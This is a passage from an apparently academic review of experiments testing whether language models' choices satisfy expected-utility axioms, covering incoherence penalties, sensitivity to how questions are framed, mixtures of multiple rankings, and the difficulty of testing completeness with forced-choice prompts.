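- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped. One pair was 100 dollars today or 105 dollars tomorrow. An answer that changed with the order counted as a violation, and so did an answer such as "incomparable".
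- For transitivity, they had models compare three options in pairs, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death.
- For continuity, they offered 20 dollars for sure or a lottery between 30 dollars and 10 dollars. They raised the chance of 30 dollars from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and expected the model to switch to the lottery once and stay with it.
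- For independence, they checked whether a preference between two lotteries survived when they mixed both with the same third lottery.

Across families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied more often than those that answered at once. Tak and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't treat the models without reasoning as economic agents, because they often fail even basic requirements.

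An agent can pass these tests without meeting the conditions. Suppose an agent refuses any risk of getting 10 dollars. She takes the sure 20 dollars at every tested chance of 30 dollars up to 95%, and the lottery at 100%. She switches only once, so she passes the continuity test even though her preferences violate continuity. The published example for independence is also easy to pass. It offers a 67% chance of 30 dollars or a 67% chance of 20 dollars, with 10 dollars otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money will take the first, including people who violate independence in Allais's problems.

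In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues also told the models to maximise their monetary gain. A model could therefore succeed by applying the objective in its instructions, even if it had no utility function beforehand. However, reasoning models also tended to maximise expected money in later tasks without this instruction. The choices of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, fitted a utility almost proportional to the amount of money.

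The same model was much less consistent about objects. It stated lower prices for selling them than for buying them, the reverse of the usual human pattern. If it traded at those prices, someone could sell it a mug and buy the mug back for less, so the mug has no single dollar value for this model.

One of the printed chains of reasoning shows how uncertain the link between an answer and a preference can be. The model had to choose between receiving 20 dollars and receiving 30. Its reasoning contains a long argument that an AI can't receive money and ends with the conclusion that the right response is "Indifferent", but the model then answered that it preferred the 30 dollars.

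### Penalties for incoherence

The classical conditions concern all possible lotteries, but an experiment yields only a finite list of answers. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity places no restriction on such a list, and therefore uses three theorems that suit finite data. Each gives a penalty that developers could calculate from a model's answers alone and use to evaluate or train the model.

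The first penalty is the largest guaranteed loss, per dollar staked, that bets based on a model's probabilities can produce. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. Someone can sell it one ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains and another that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. The model's probabilities make these tickets worth 35 and 25 cents, so it would pay 60 cents for a guaranteed 50 cents. The penalty here is 10 cents. It is zero exactly when some set of consistent probabilities fits the model's answers.

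The second penalty concerns purchases. Suppose a model has 10 dollars to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs 2 dollars and coffee 1 dollar, it buys four teas and two coffees. When the prices are reversed, it buys two teas and four coffees. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for 8 dollars. No utility function that always rises with more tea or coffee can explain both choices. To remove the conflict, we have to shrink both budgets to 80% when we work out what the model could have afforded, so the penalty is 0.2.

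Andrews at first wrote that this penalty is zero only for consistent choices. The current version of the paper corrects this, because the penalty can also be zero when choices conflict, if one combination costs exactly the whole budget. Drawing the prices at random avoids the problem.

The third penalty checks beliefs and utilities together, based on whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain a model's investments. In February 2026 Andrews knew of no direct test of this kind on language models, but he reports that Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on budgets in 2023. On the scale where the tea and coffee choices score 0.8 and consistent choices score 1, GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 in each of four domains, though it had only two goods to choose between. In 2025 Chadwick and colleagues constructed guaranteed losses for language models, using both inconsistent probabilities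 and cyclic preferences.

Andrews stresses that making a model coherent doesn't determine which objective it pursues. A finite set of consistent choices usually fits many utility functions. Even if complete data identified the objective, it might not be a good one. If an agent meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions with a utility function $u$, an agent with all the opposite preferences meets them with $-u$. For example, one might prefer outcomes in which more people survive and the other outcomes in which more people die, and both would pass every test of the conditions.

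### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they estimated depend on how the questions are presented. They translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased them and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also put the questions after long records of unrelated software work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed closely correlated across these changes.

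Other ways of measuring values had looked less stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested three assumptions behind studies that use surveys to determine which culture's values a model shares. The assumptions are that the results are stable, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model adopt a culture's perspective. They found significant limitations, which Julia Li's research brief *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) summarises as a failure of all three assumptions. The brief also describes a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues, in which models showed a coherent structure of values only after a prompt gave them a personality.

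Results also depend on the format of the test. *STONIC* (2026) had models rate responses, choose between responses and write their own. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to one response, chose a different one after the order was reversed, and then wrote about safety and control in its own response. Averaging the three results would produce a profile of values that matches none of them.

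These findings come from surveys and ratings, not repeated choices between pairs, so they don't directly refute *Utility Engineering*. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested that paper's method more directly in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They pointed out that translations and typing errors leave the model's task unchanged, and that the software records had nothing to do with the questions. They instead asked five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any such task. The models made over 1.2 million choices.

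In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture and which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, they compared the choices made in every pair of settings, and 37% of these comparisons showed significant differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, against 15 for the less capable Llama-3.1-8B.

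A second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The broad order of different kinds of outcomes stayed the same across settings, as Mazeika and colleagues would predict. But the exchange rates (how many units of one good the model values as much as one unit of another) changed by a median factor of 2.47.

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper derived such exchange rates by fitting the utility of $N$ units of a good to the curve $a\ln N + b$. Because the curve is logarithmic, a small change in utility can correspond to a large change in quantity. If $a$ is 0.5, adding 0.45 to the utility of a good divides the amount needed to match a given utility by $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. The utilities in that study ran from roughly −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.45 could change an exchange rate this much while leaving the broad ranking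 intact.

A defender of stable utilities could reply that a model writing a video script in a user's voice isn't reporting its own preferences. Andrews likewise recommends keeping a model in one role during a test, since it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree. The reply is reasonable for the video script, but less so for a news article or a school essay, where the model isn't told to speak as somebody else. It also weakens the claim that a model has one utility function, because we would have to say which role the function belongs to. Testing the model without a task doesn't solve this, since Trhlik and colleagues found that this setting produced distinctive preferences rather than an average of those in the other settings.

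### One noisy ranking or several?

Even in a fixed setting, a model's inconsistent choices may reflect several rankings rather than random noise around one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings.

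If all options have the same kind of noise, choices should become more reliable as the gap in utility between options grows. A model that picks Cardiff over Bangkok 84% of the time, and Bangkok over Amsterdam 60% of the time, should pick Cardiff over Amsterdam at least 84% of the time. In nearly all cases, Chawla and colleagues found significantly more violations of this rule than noise would explain. They still found them when they held the wording and the order fixed.

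These violations don't automatically refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their model lets the spread differ between outcomes. Suppose Cardiff and Bangkok have the means and spreads from the earlier example, and Amsterdam has mean 0 and a spread of 4. The formula then gives 84% for Cardiff over Bangkok and 60% for Bangkok over Amsterdam, but only 69% for Cardiff over Amsterdam, which breaks the rule even though each city has a fixed mean utility.

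But one of the examples is a problem for both versions. GPT-OSS 20B selected a male athlete for sacrifice over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, the option with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, whatever the spreads. If the three majorities are real, the athlete's mean would have to be higher than the executive's, the executive's higher than the old woman's, and the old woman's higher than the athlete's, which is impossible.

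Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The researchers fitted a mixture of rankings to the answers and found that it often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. In the runaway car scenario, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and 2.57 for humans.

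They connect the rankings with the different values of the millions of people whose writing the models learned from. The factual tasks make this doubtful as a general explanation, because OLMo 3 7B needed an effective 4.86 rankings for city populations, which have nothing to do with values. The extra rankings may partly reflect systematic mistakes. The fitting method also became less reliable with five rankings in their checks, so the highest counts are the least secure. The mixture is still a serious rival to a single utility function, but it may describe a model's errors as well as its preferences.

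### Why a forced choice hides missing comparisons

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition requires an agent to prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Several of these studies report on "completeness" but measure something else. Mazeika and colleagues measure how decisively and consistently a model chooses. Tak and colleagues mainly measure whether its answers stay the same when the options are swapped. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts a model as complete if it always answers with one of the options on the menu.

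A forced choice can't test whether a language model's preferences are complete. The language model may prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent or have no ranking, but it can only answer "A" or "B". Even when it has no ranking, the utility model treats its answer as evidence about the utilities of A and B. A good fit therefore can't show that the language model had a preference in every case.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when a choice is close, models often pick the same letter even after the two options are swapped. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" whether option A was 3,000 dollars or a car. Tak and colleagues would count this as a violation of completeness, but Mazeika and colleagues read it as indifference. In support, they show that utilities predict choices much better if such answers count as a 50–50 split. They also found that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the sum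 rose to 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when it fell to 1,000.

This is good evidence that the repeated "A" doesn't express a preference for whatever comes first. But it doesn't show whether the agent is indifferent between the options or can't compare them. An agent who can't rank a car against 3,000 dollars may still prefer 10,000 dollars to the car and the car to 1,000 dollars. As with the egg and the album, adding a small bonus would be more informative. An agent who is indifferent between the car and 3,000 dollars must prefer 3,050 dollars to the car, but an agent who can't rank them need not.

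*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a suitable design, comparing graded versions of one statement with a fixed alternative, but its prompts also allow only "A" or "B" as answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also offers "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide". An experiment could combine the two designs by offering all four answers while raising the sum of money in small steps.

The extra answers help only if models use them properly. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a description of somebody's preferences and asked them to compare bundles of goods. The two models in one experiment always answered correctly when the description settled the comparison, but when it didn't, they almost never said so. The test concerned other people's preferences, but the result means we can't treat a model's failure to say "cannot decide" as evidence that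 its own preferences are complete.

Noise makes the small bonus hard to interpret as well. Suppose a model is indifferent between the car and 3,000 dollars, with spreads of 0.8 and 0.6, and an extra 50 dollars raises the mean utility of the money by 0.05. The model should then pick the money 52% of the time. An experimenter would need about 2,400 independent answers to estimate that share to within two percentage points. With fewer answers, the experimenter could not tell the result from a missing comparison.

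Offers to swap could provide a separate test. An experimenter could give the model the car and offer 3,050 dollars for it, then start again by giving it 3,050 dollars and offering the car. If the model is indifferent between the car and 3,000 dollars, it should accept the first offer and refuse the second. If it doesn't rank the car against either sum and swaps only for something it prefers, it will refuse both. A model that keeps whatever it has would also refuse both, so the experiment should include an offer of 10,000 dollars for the car, which GPT-4o would probably accept, judging by its earlier answers.
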